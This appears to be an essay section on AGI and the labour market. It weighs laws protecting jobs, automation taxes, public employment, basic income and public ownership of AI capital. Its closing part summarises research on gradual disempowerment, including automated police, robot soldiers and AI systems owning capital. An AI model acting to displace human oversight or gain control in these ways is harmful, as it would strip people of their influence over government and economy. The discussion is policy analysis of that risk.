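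It would be more telling if pay in some occupation began to follow the price of AI that could do the same job, falling whenever that price fell. Wages behave this way in Restrepo's model once AI can do everything a group of workers does, and this could happen to translators or programmers long before it happened to everyone. Researchers could look for it by comparing payroll records, such as ADP's, with what AI companies charge for equivalent work.

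## Whether law can keep people in paid work

Even where AI can do a job more cheaply than a person, a legislature can forbid employers to use it. The third step in the case for abstention is that no law can keep people in work without unacceptable drawbacks. A law or a union contract can ban the automation of a task, or require employers to keep people working alongside the machine or have a person approve what it does. Other laws make it expensive to dismiss staff, or tax the machines that replace them. Governments can also fund research into tools that help workers, or hire people themselves.

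Bans on automating a task usually have some purpose besides protecting jobs. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, mainly to protect patients. A much older ban, on drivers filling their own cars with petrol, now survives partly to protect jobs.

### New Jersey's petrol attendants

New Jersey has forbidden drivers to fill their own tanks since 1949, so every petrol station has to employ attendants. According to an economics professor writing in The Conversation, the main motive was to stop a cheaper competitor, not to save jobs. In the late 1940s, Irving Reingold opened a self-service station in Hackensack and charged less than his competitors. They tried to intimidate him, including with a drive-by shooting at the station, and when that failed they campaigned for a ban, publicly citing safety and the protection of jobs. By the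 late 1960s, nearly half of the American states had such bans. Most repealed them as pumps became safer and drivers could pay by card, and Oregon's full repeal in 2023 left New Jersey as the last state with one.

The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) estimates that New Jersey has about 7,000 attendants, who earn around $16 an hour. The work requires no qualifications, but it accounts for well under one per cent of jobs in the state.

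The best estimate of the cost comes from Oregon, which in 2018 began allowing self-service petrol in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. Melo (2024), in *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, compared prices in those counties and in larger ones before and after the change. In a summary for the Cato Institute, he reports that petrol became 4.4 cents a gallon cheaper where drivers could serve themselves. He expects a larger effect in New Jersey, where labour costs more. But Dodds, of the motoring organisation AAA, said in the East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023) that the bans had not been a significant factor in prices in either state.

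If Melo's figure holds for New Jersey, and its roughly six million drivers each use the national average of 656 gallons a year, the ban costs them about $170 million a year. That is roughly $25,000 for each attendant's job, while a full-time attendant on $16 an hour earns about $33,000. So the extra money drivers pay is, very roughly, the attendants' wages. The ban has other drawbacks, such as less choice. Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee's opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, blames it for keeping a popular chain of travel stops out of the state.

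The ban has lasted because each driver loses only about $29 a year and many like the service. Nearly three-quarters of residents opposed repeal in a 2022 Rutgers poll. Governor Phil Murphy said in 2019 that trying to reverse the ban would be "political suicide". After the pandemic, the petrol stations' association switched to supporting repeal because its members were struggling to find attendants, but it could not get the ban repealed.

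Two other conditions helped New Jersey's law keep attendants in work, and AI may not meet either. A driver in Newark can't easily buy petrol in Texas, so stations elsewhere take little business from those in New Jersey. And the alternative to an attendant is for drivers to pump their own petrol, which takes no less effort now than it did in 1949, whereas AI keeps getting cheaper and better.

### Staffing rules at American ports

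Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have won some of the strongest protections against automation. *Done Deal* (Schuler, 2025) reports that their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, signed a contract in March 2025 that runs to September 2030 and raises wages by 62 per cent. The contract rules out fully automated terminals. FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* describes a minimum of one union worker per gantry crane, a ban on AI in clerical work, and a penalty of up to $10,000 a day for breaking the contract.

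These rules slow the loss of work but do not stop it. Employers agreed to add one job for each semi-automated crane, but Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that this is less labour than a port without such cranes would need. The Port of Virginia has 116 semi-automated cranes and plans to add 36. In New Jersey, the new workers will maintain the cranes instead of operating them. An employer that saved more than $3.65 million a year by breaking the contract could pay the daily fine all year and still gain, unless the union went on strike.

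Dockworkers have a bargaining position that translators do not, because a container bound for Philadelphia has to land somewhere near Philadelphia. Port operators complained during the negotiations that American ports were falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune (2025)), but those ports are only loosely rivals to American ones.

### Limits on dismissal in China

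Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", but several courts and arbitration panels have ruled that adopting AI does not count as one. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the best-known case. An employee named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of language models. When the models took over his work, his company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled the dismissal unlawful, holding that a major change means something like a merger or relocation and that the pay cut made the offer unreasonable.

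In a similar case in Guangzhou, a court awarded a graphic designer 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 his employer had already paid him. The judge wrote that employers cannot shift the risks of normal technological updates onto employees. But the problem is enforcement, as Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) shows. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, thinks the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

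The rulings also protect workers' money more than their jobs. Zhou's company had offered him 311,695 yuan. Even double that is only about 25 months of his salary, so a firm with a cheap and lasting substitute would recover it in a little over two years. Limits on dismissal do nothing for people whom no firm has hired yet, and the American payroll data show the effect of AI mostly in hiring. The limits might even hurt young people, because an employer who can't easily dismiss staff may hesitate to hire them. They also don't affect a new company that starts with AI and never employs anyone.

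China's central government has since asked employers to do more. Its October 2026 guidelines set out 18 tasks, including a mechanism for assessing the risk AI poses to jobs (Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026)). According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the guidelines favour using AI first where labour is short or the work is dangerous, and controlling its pace in industries that employ many people. They also encourage companies to give workers advance notice. If the harm comes mainly from the speed of change, measures like these could prevent much of it. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) classes policies that buy time as "brakes", a term that fits most job-protecting law.

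### Taxes on automation and the direction of research

A tax on automation changes the employer's sums. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine that does the same work costs $28. A 10 per cent tax on the machine raises its cost to $30.80, and the employer keeps the worker. More generally, the tax has to exceed

t = w/c − 1

where w is the cost of the worker and c is the cost of the machine for the same work.

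Many countries tax labour more heavily than machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. They argued that this gap encourages firms to install machines that replace people but hardly raise productivity. Removing the gap would therefore save some jobs with very little loss of output.

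The same tax does little against a much cheaper machine. If AI does the work of a $30-an-hour employee for $3 an hour, the tax rate has to exceed 900 per cent to make the employee cheaper. At 30 cents an hour, it has to exceed 9,900 per cent. A tax that high is effectively a ban. The tax office would also have to decide which software replaces a worker and which helps one. A lower tax could still raise revenue, but it would not keep anyone in the job.

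Governments could instead try to influence which machines people invent. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who also led the payroll study, described a "Turing trap" in a 2022 essay. He thinks researchers, businesses and policymakers all have too much incentive to imitate human abilities and too little to extend them. Workers lose bargaining power when machines imitate them, but they can do new things and stay indispensable when machines assist them. Research grants, government purchasing and tax credits could all favour machines that assist workers.

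Steering makes most sense for AI of limited ability. A program that helps a nurse diagnose patients may need only modest improvement before it can diagnose them alone, and AGI could by definition do so. To keep the tools dependent on people, a government would have to prevent that improvement, which comes close to not building AGI at all. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz reach a related conclusion in *Steering Technological Progress*. In their model, the benefit of steering innovation towards workers grows at first as technology makes labour less valuable. Past a certain point the benefit shrinks, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

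### The rising cost of a protected job

The small invented economy used earlier to explain wages can also show what an economy loses by banning automation. It has 100 workers and needs design and delivery. Suppose AI can do both, but the law reserves delivery for people. Without the law, the wage is 1 however much compute there is.

| Units of compute | Output with the law | Output without it | Output lost per worker | Wage gained per worker |
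|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 16 | 4 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 10,100 | 81 | 9 |
| 160,000 | 4,000 | 40,100 | 361 | 19 |

The law works in the sense that everyone has a job, wages keep rising, and workers receive half of all income. But the cost of each job rises much faster than the wage, because human deliveries limit what the rest of the economy can produce. In the last row, the country gives up 361 for each worker so that the worker can earn 19 more. If it let AI make the deliveries, it could pay every worker the same 20 out of the proceeds and still have far more left over, though the owners of AI may not agree to pay.

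The result depends on whether the protected job is what Restrepo calls bottleneck work. Petrol attendants do not hold up the rest of the economy, so protecting their jobs costs no more than their wages. The same might be true of judges. If AI could decide cases for almost nothing, a country that insisted on human judges would pay their salaries and wait somewhat longer for verdicts. The burden would be small unless AI agents signed so many contracts that the courts faced a thousand times as many disputes.

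A country could therefore protect many jobs at a bearable cost if it chose the right ones, but it could not protect them all. A rule that kept people in energy, logistics and research would preserve labour's share of income, but the cost of protecting those jobs grows without limit.

### Competition from places without the rules

A national law binds all firms in the country equally, so they can't use AI to undercut one another, but foreign firms still can. If a French law required human translators, French publishers could send their books to a foreign agency that used AI instead. France could ban imports made with AI, but its inspectors could hardly tell whether a person or an AI had translated a novel. Nursing, teaching and hairdressing are safer from foreign competition because someone has to provide them locally. But exporters still bear some of the cost, since their taxes help fund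 human nurses.

Governments also compete with one another for power. According to The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026), China's leaders want companies to adopt AI quickly and avoid layoffs, and in May 2026 they were relying mainly on encouragement. Friedman thinks the two aims conflict, since a country that wants to dominate AI industries should not be surprised when employers use AI to replace workers.

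An international agreement could stop countries from undercutting each other, but the output they gave up by keeping the law would still grow, giving each government more reason to leave. In the table, a country that dropped the law would multiply its output by 2.6 in the first row and by ten in the last. Other governments would also struggle to notice a quiet breach, because they would have to check the staffing of millions of offices.

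### Sperling's case for full employment

Public employment avoids most of these problems. The government lets firms automate as they like, taxes some of the gains, and offers a job to anyone who can't find one. Because these jobs produce nothing for sale, foreign firms can't undercut them. Each job costs the government the wage plus supervision and equipment, and better AI does not raise that cost.

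Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economics and now runs the Economic Dignity Lab at Georgetown University, makes the political case for this approach. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that full employment should be the goal of policy if AI destroys many jobs. Most popular proposals would instead give every American an equal payment or an equal stake in AI companies. He agrees that the country would need to tax concentrated AI wealth and share it widely, but he has four objections to equal payments. They do not account for the dignity and purpose that people find in work, or for how much workers' pay and power depend on full employment. They would probably use up the money that could create jobs, and they would not put people to work on things the country needs, such as care.

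Sperling's model is the New Deal. Unemployment reached 24.9 per cent in 1933, and Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques could cost much less than housing, feeding and supervising people in work programmes. But Roosevelt chose the programmes to preserve people's self-respect. Sperling adds that taxpayers support public spending more readily when they believe the recipients are contributing what they can. He does not want the punitive work requirements of some welfare programmes, and he would count much unpaid care as work that deserves recognition and pay.

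His plan would require a very large public payroll. If a quarter of the 163.6 million Americans now in work lost their jobs, and the government hired all of them full-time at a petrol attendant's $16 an hour, wages alone would cost about $1.4 trillion a year, or between 4 and 5 per cent of current national output. A country growing rich from AI could afford that, but organising useful work for 41 million people might be harder than paying them.

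Sperling's second objection is weaker if AI can do everything. Full employment raises pay today because employers have to compete for workers they need. If the government were the only employer that wanted workers, their pay would depend on its budget, just as an equal payment would. Getting private employers to compete for workers again would require the kind of bans or taxes that become more expensive as AI improves.

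### Whether such jobs would be worth having

A job that exists only because of a law may lack part of what people value in work. The gas station attendant in New Jersey at least saves an elderly driver from standing in the rain. A worker who watches a crane that needs no watching is in a worse position, as is a radiologist who has to approve the diagnoses of a more accurate machine. If she always agrees with the machine, she adds nothing except someone to hold responsible, and if she overrules it, she will usually be wrong. Mosley's *AI and the Jobless Future* (2026) cites Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which most people replaced by machines are in the military or do useless work, and eventually revolt.

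The case for Sperling's care jobs is stronger, because many patients want a person's company even if a machine could give them their pills. He also cites data showing that men in Roosevelt's Civilian Conservation Corps lived longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives. But those men went on to work in an economy where employers needed workers, so the result gives little evidence about people who would spend a whole career on the public payroll.

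The third step of the argument is therefore wrong if the harm is unemployment alone, because a rich country could probably employ everyone who wanted a job, even without an international agreement. The step is much stronger if the harm is that employers no longer need most people. Law can delay that and can reserve some occupations for people indefinitely. But to prevent it across the economy, countries would have to agree on restrictions that cost them more every year, until they were giving up most of what they had built AGI to do.

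## Whether taxes and transfers could replace wages

Public jobs and cash payments both depend on the government's ability to tax what AI produces. The fourth step in the case for abstention is that transfers cannot make up for what people lose. Part of that loss is income, and we can at least estimate whether tax revenue could replace it. Whether those in power would keep paying and what people get from work besides money are separate questions.

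### Who would receive the income

Three economists in Warsaw and Vienna have compared most of the schemes on offer. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe the economy with one equation:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output. K is physical capital, which includes buildings, ordinary machines, computers and robots. H is human thinking, and AI is software that does similar work. G combines human thinking and AI into instructions, and F combines those instructions with physical capital. Physical capital and instructions are complements here, so neither is much use without the other.

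The results depend on how well software can substitute for people. If AI remains only a tool, or takes over some essential tasks but not others, human thinking stays scarce and the labour share eventually settles near its old level. If AI can do every essential task, the labour share tends to zero, as in Restrepo's model.

Growiec and colleagues find that software's share of income also tends to zero, so the income would not go to the software's owners either. Suppose a country has 1,000 robots, each of which needs an operator, and only 100 people who can do the job. An extra operator is very valuable. Once a program can do the job, its owner can make a copy for every robot at almost no cost, and after that only another robot would raise output. The income therefore goes to whoever owns the robots and, for the same reason, the compute.

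This assumes that each input is paid roughly according to what it contributes. A company with the only program that could run the robots might charge a high price for every copy, and Growiec and colleagues accept that income from software could rise sharply for a while. But they conclude that, in the long run, only policies that affect the ownership of compute and robots, or the income from them, will reduce inequality.

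Ownership matters because it is far more unequal than the ability to work. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues use American figures from Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which puts the coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now.

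Trammell and Patel expect worse, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing. A cheap house in Kansas City, for example, contributes nothing to a data centre. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares. The highest recorded national income Gini coefficient is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

If a government taxes all income at rate t and pays the revenue back in equal amounts, the Gini coefficient falls from G to (1 − t)G. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.42 would take a 53 per cent tax, and that would only restore the level of inequality that Americans have today before redistribution. Keeping people out of poverty would cost much less.

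### The cost of a basic income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider paying each American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a person living alone. They put the cost at over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

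The bill for about 340 million people is $5.1 trillion, or 16 per cent of annual output of roughly $32 trillion. In the table, today's output is set at 100, of which workers are assumed to receive 60. In the other two columns, AI has doubled output and capital takes 80 per cent.

| | Today | Output doubles, same payment | Output doubles, payment doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
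| Income from work | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Cost of the basic income | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Cost as a share of output | 16% | 8% | 16% |
| Cost as a share of capital income | 40% | 10% | 20% |

Today the payment would take two-fifths of all capital income, but after the doubling it would take a tenth. The payment would fall short of the 20 that workers had lost, whereas a payment of $30,000 would more than cover it.

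If wages disappeared, replacing the full 60 would take 30 per cent of the doubled output. Shared equally, that is about $56,000 a year for every American, including children. Many families would gain, but a surgeon would lose most of her income, because equal payments would replace the total lost in wages rather than what each person lost.

American taxes already take about 25 per cent of output. If public spending kept pace with the economy, replacing wages as well would bring the total to 55 per cent. That is a heavy burden, though France and Denmark already collect more than 40 per cent. A rich country that owned its share of the machines could probably afford to replace wages, provided that output grew. If AI replaced workers while barely raising output, replacing wages alone would take nearly 60 per cent of output.

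Growth would not automatically raise the money either, because American law taxes capital lightly. In their most disruptive scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume that productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than official projections, that the number of workers falls by 6 per cent, and that all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. They estimate that the government would collect about 15 per cent of that income, compared with the 25.9 per cent that households in the richest fifth pay on average. After thirty years, federal debt would be lower by 49 per cent of national output, or by 94 per cent if those households received part of the extra income as pay.

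### The welfare state that already exists

Matt Bruenig, who writes about social policy, argues in *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026) that the most boring and well-established social democratic policies would handle AI's effects on the distribution of income perfectly well. He separates these distributional effects from AI's direct effects, such as students cheating or companion programs replacing friends, which he thinks are hard to predict and will each need their own solution.

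The population figures partly support him. Of about 340 million Americans, 163.6 million have jobs, so more than half already live without a wage of their own. Children, students, pensioners, disabled people and full-time parents depend on relatives, savings or the state. For generations, governments have sent money every month to tens of millions of people who do not work.

But the precedent is more useful for distributing money than for raising it. Much of the support for people without jobs comes from other people's wages, either within a family or through payroll taxes, and AGI would shrink those wages. Dynan and colleagues add that Americans see Social Security as something retired people have earned by working, which protects it politically. A thirty-year-old who had never had a job could not claim to have earned support that way. In a poll that Bruenig cites, 54 per cent of Americans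 wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 per cent preferred direct income support.

### What to tax

Taxing wages stops working as the labour share falls. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show that the most such a tax can raise, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5, a labour share of 60 per cent allows a maximum of 46 per cent of output. With a labour share of 4 per cent, as in the invented economy once AI could do everything, the maximum is below 4 per cent.

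Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes instead, for as long as people remain the main consumers. Anyone who spends pays a consumption tax, including someone who lives on inherited shares, and the tax does not penalise saving. Suppose an investor has $100 and can earn 10 per cent by waiting a year. With a 50 per cent sales tax, the investor can buy $66.67 of goods now or $73.33 next year, so waiting still brings 10 per cent more. A 50 per cent tax on the investment income would cut that gain to 5 per cent.

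The drawback of taxing consumption is that people who live on a basic income pay the tax too. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all present American taxes from consumption would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent. Adding the 8 per cent of output from the middle column of the table brings the rate to about 50 per cent. At that rate, a basic income of $15,000 buys only $10,000 of goods. To deliver $15,000 of goods, the government would have to pay about $23,400 and set the rate at 56 per cent. Higher rates also give people more reason to evade the tax.

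Consumption taxes fail if very rich owners, or the AI systems themselves, reinvest nearly everything and consume almost nothing. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI capital directly, comparing the problem to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4 per cent. A higher rate gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later.

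Growiec and colleagues, by contrast, find that taxing capital and sharing out the proceeds reduces inequality more than taxing consumption does, because it falls only on the most concentrated income. They disagree with Korinek and Lockwood mostly because they deliberately do not model how people decide to save, so in their framework a tax changes who receives the income from robots but not how many robots are built. Korinek and Lockwood do model saving, so they worry that taxing capital would lead to fewer robots. Trammell and Patel also accept that taxing capital would slow growth, but favor doing so anyway, at progressive rates, because a flat consumption tax would leave ownership concentrated.

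Most taxes on particular parts of the AI economy are taxes on either capital or consumption. An annual charge on each robot taxes capital and discourages building robots, whereas a charge on robot cleaning in people's homes taxes consumption. Some economists have proposed taxing the use of tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when the final consumer buys them. Growiec and colleagues judge a tax on AI software the least effective option in the long run because they expect the income from software to dwindle.

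Land is well suited to taxation because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it. But Trammell and Patel put the income from all natural resources at no more than about 5 per cent of total income. Even taxing all of it away would not pay for a basic income that costs 8 per cent of output. Taxing monopoly profits might raise more. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a government could tax these profits very heavily without discouraging useful investment, if it could distinguish them from ordinary returns on risky projects.

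### Shares instead of cheques

Universal basic capital would give everyone an ownership stake in productive assets, including AI hardware. In a simple calculation, if everyone owned equal parts of half of all capital and the other half stayed as concentrated as share ownership is now, the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. A 50 per cent tax that the government paid back equally would have the same effect.

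The differences between taxation and public ownership are practical. Dynan and colleagues note that a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while selling off a public stake would meet more legal and political obstacles. Companies also work hard to reduce their taxes so that they can pay their owners more, which would benefit a public owner too. Growiec and colleagues point out that a payment needs a rule to keep it growing with the economy, whereas a stake in all capital grows by itself. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

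Several plans of this kind have been proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, which is a government-run investment fund. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) discusses the choices involved. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund. A plan in Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* would make all large listed companies contribute 2 per cent of their value in shares every year. Each adult who votes would receive an account that tracks the whole stock market, but could not withdraw from it for at least 20 years.

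If the companies in Sanders's plan were worth $10 trillion, the fund would own $5 trillion. Paying out 4 per cent a year would give each American about $590. At that rate, a dividend of $15,000 would require a fund of about $128 trillion, four times the country's yearly output. So the stake would replace wages only if AI companies became enormously more valuable, or if the fund also owned much of the rest of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood see the stake's dependence on AI companies' value as an advantage, because it makes the stake work like insurance. The stake pays little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if AI transforms the economy, which is when people would need the money.

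Noema's plan covers more companies but builds up the public's stake slowly. At 2 per cent a year, that stake would reach about a third after 20 years and half after about 35. The plan would not cover unlisted companies. Trammell and Patel report that these hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

A government could also give each person some compute to use or rent out. This would be basic capital in a single asset, and particular chips would be a poor asset to hold. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks the most advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value every year, mainly because better hardware replaces it. At that rate, a $10,000 chip would be worth about $1,700 after five years. A grant would hold its value better if it were a fixed share of the country's supply of compute.

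Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project for countries to cap the production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. They treat this as a capital tax that is harder to evade, since companies pay before they build. The cap might also protect the labour share directly, as a limit on compute would in Restrepo's model.

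### Capital that moves away or never gets built

Owners can avoid a national tax on capital by investing elsewhere. California faces a similar risk on a smaller scale. According to Noema's *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It*, the richest 1 per cent pay half of the state's income and capital gains taxes, and Elon Musk and the founders of Google have already left. But Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that a permanent wealth tax in California would still raise substantial revenue after such departures.

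Trammell and Patel expect AGI to make the problem worse. Today a factory needs skilled workers, who are not available everywhere, but a robot factory could go almost anywhere. Fast growth also makes moving capital easier, because owners need only redirect new investment. If two countries start with equal capital and one raises its tax, the low-tax country will have twice as much as the other after around a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, or after one year if it earns 100 per cent.

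This objection is serious for taxes on capital where it is located, but weaker for other ways of sharing the gains. A country can collect a consumption tax wherever the robots are, as long as the customers stay. Growiec and colleagues mention a scheme that would base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country, so moving a data centre to Dubai would not reduce the contribution. A country with many rich customers could use such rules without waiting for a global agreement.

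Albrecht raises an objection that would hold even under a global agreement. If savers insist on a return of 5 per cent after tax, and every country taxes capital income at 50 per cent, nobody will build a machine that earns less than 10 per cent. Workers will then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages will fall, while owners still get their 5 per cent. Workers bear the loss of output, and paying them all the tax revenue would not fully make up for it.

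Albrecht's argument concerns a transition in which people still earn much of their income from work, and for that period it is a good reason to prefer taxes on consumption, land and monopoly profits. The argument is weaker once wages are close to zero, because the tax can't reduce them much further, although slower growth would still mean smaller payments later. Albrecht also doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. If it stopped at 30 per cent, governments would have less lost income to replace.

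### Work incentives and timing

The usual worry about generous benefits is that people will stop working. If no employer needs them, their stopping does little harm to output, and The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* makes the case that automation should ease the concern. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* objects that welfare can also encourage a damaging way of life. That objection is about how people might live without work, so it would apply however easily a government could pay them.

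Incentives matter most while AI can do only part of the work. In the hypothetical economy where AI designed goods and people delivered them, a payment large enough to make many drivers quit would be very costly. In The New Republic's account, supporters of basic income argue for it as a bridge to better work, and they do not usually present it as a substitute for employment. A sensible scheme might therefore start small and grow as labour's share of income fell.

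Job losses could also come before output has grown enough to make a basic income easier to fund. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes more than 23 years to double, and until then a basic income costs closer to 16 per cent of output than 8. Dynan and colleagues warn against waiting for clear evidence, because American policymakers discussed the job losses from Chinese imports largely after the damage had become entrenched. They suggest laws that take effect automatically, for instance when unemployment stays above a set level or capital's share of income passes a threshold.

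An automatic rule suits taxes and benefits better than share purchases. By the time capital's share of income had risen enough to trigger purchases, share prices would probably have risen too, so the public would be paying existing owners for the gains it had hoped to receive. A fund meant to insure people against AGI has to buy early or, as Sanders proposes, take shares without paying for them.

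In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar proposes instead to tax AI and create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, adjusting the tax rate as needed. The tax would respond quickly to job losses, but the rate would have to rise fastest when companies found it most profitable to replace people.

### Countries that own no AI

All the calculations so far concern a country whose residents own most of the machines. In their equation for national income, Growiec and colleagues multiply the income from capital by (1 − ζ), where ζ is the fraction of capital that foreigners own. Suppose a country produces 100 and its residents receive all of it. AI then doubles output and replaces every worker, but foreigners own nine-tenths of the machines. The residents now receive 20. Measured inequality among them may fall, because the largest incomes go abroad. The effect would be the same if AI systems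 owned the machines instead of foreigners.

The government could tax the foreign owners' profits before they left the country. It would need 44 per cent of those profits to bring residents back to 100, and the owners could put their next robots somewhere else. If the machines were abroad from the start, there would be no local profits to tax. A tax on imported AI services would not help much, since residents would be the ones paying it. Large, rich markets have ways to deal with capital flight that a poor country lacks.

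Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones for about 75 years, largely by combining foreign equipment with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or end once capital can replace labour, after which countries' relative wealth would roughly reflect how much capital each started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources bring in only around 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

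The current proposals do little for people outside the United States. Sanders's fund and Noema's accounts are for Americans. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) also starts with the United States, where the company is based and where people use its models most.

Paying $15,000 a year to all 8 billion people would cost $120 trillion, roughly everything the world now produces. A payment of $1,500 would cost about a tenth of that and still exceed the average income in the poorest countries. The world could therefore afford a meaningful payment even before AGI, but rich countries now give well under one per cent of their income in foreign aid. Trammell and Patel call redistribution between countries even more utopian than a global tax on capital. For people in countries that own no AI, the fourth step of the argument may therefore hold on grounds of income alone, regardless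 of how they would feel about losing the work.

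## Whether people whose work is not needed could keep their income and rights

A rich country that owned its machines could probably afford to replace wages. But the payments would have to continue for generations after the people receiving them had stopped being useful to whoever paid. Suppose the owners of AI promise everyone else a third of what it produces in return for permission to automate the whole economy, and voters agree because both sides gain. Twenty years later, the owners would be richer if they stopped paying, and workers can no longer threaten to stop working.

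Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, even if both sides would benefit from such a promise. The workers in the example have lost their leverage, the ability to withhold something another party needs or to harm it. If nothing except leverage would have kept the payments going, they could stop even while they were still affordable.

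### Why owners and governments have needed people

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest rather than his kindness. It argues that capitalism made most people richer because owners and workers needed each other. Machines multiplied what a worker could do, but "a thousand times zero is zero", so factory owners still had to hire someone. They also needed customers with money to spend and staff who could read. Workers used the owners' need for them to bargain, and after much conflict they won part of the gains.

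AGI could end the need for human workers. The author imagines about 10,000 people who own all the AI and robots and trade the products with one another. A strike would give workers no leverage over these owners because nobody would want their labour, and a revolt would face robot soldiers that never hesitate or change sides. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed taxing capital to pay everyone an income. The author thinks that anyone who counts on this is relying on the owners' benevolence.

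The essay does not consider that everyone else could go on working for each other. In Restrepo's model of an AGI economy, a group that withdrew to a zone without AI could produce what it used to. People who still had land, tools and energy would therefore not starve just because the owners were indifferent to them. The danger is greater for people who have none of these resources, or whose resources the owners also want.

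*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to governments. People influence a state openly by voting, but also because it depends on them for taxes and as soldiers, police and officials. If a government mistreats its soldiers' families, the army may refuse to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. They think the importance of this dependence is hard to see because no one has ever lived without it.

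AI could fill all of these roles. Elections might continue, but ministers would rely on AI to draft and interpret the law, and automated police could stop protests before they began. Nobody would have to plan this, since each ministry or company would only be adopting a cheaper system its rivals already used. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

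Redistribution can make the political problem worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, households depend on it for nearly everything, while it needs very little from them. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, this gives the government economic leverage over its citizens. The more of their wages it replaces, the more they have to lose if they cannot control it.

However, work has often given people little leverage, and some people have a secure income without being needed. Slave owners in the American South depended on enslaved people but gave them no rights. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but can rarely become citizens. The governments there support citizens whose labour they could largely do without.

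The argument also relies on a forecast about technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled while some essential work still required people, they would keep part of their leverage.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AGI to oil. A government that gets its revenue from oil gains little from better schools, so it has less reason to build them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their revenue from AI to neglect people for the same reason, and call this incentive the intelligence curse. They think it could be stronger than the incentive oil creates, because an oil state still needs human soldiers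 and officials, and oil eventually runs out.

They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. But this only shows how little a government depends on its people's work. A country that taxed AI capital to replace lost wages would look like an oil state even if it treated its citizens well.

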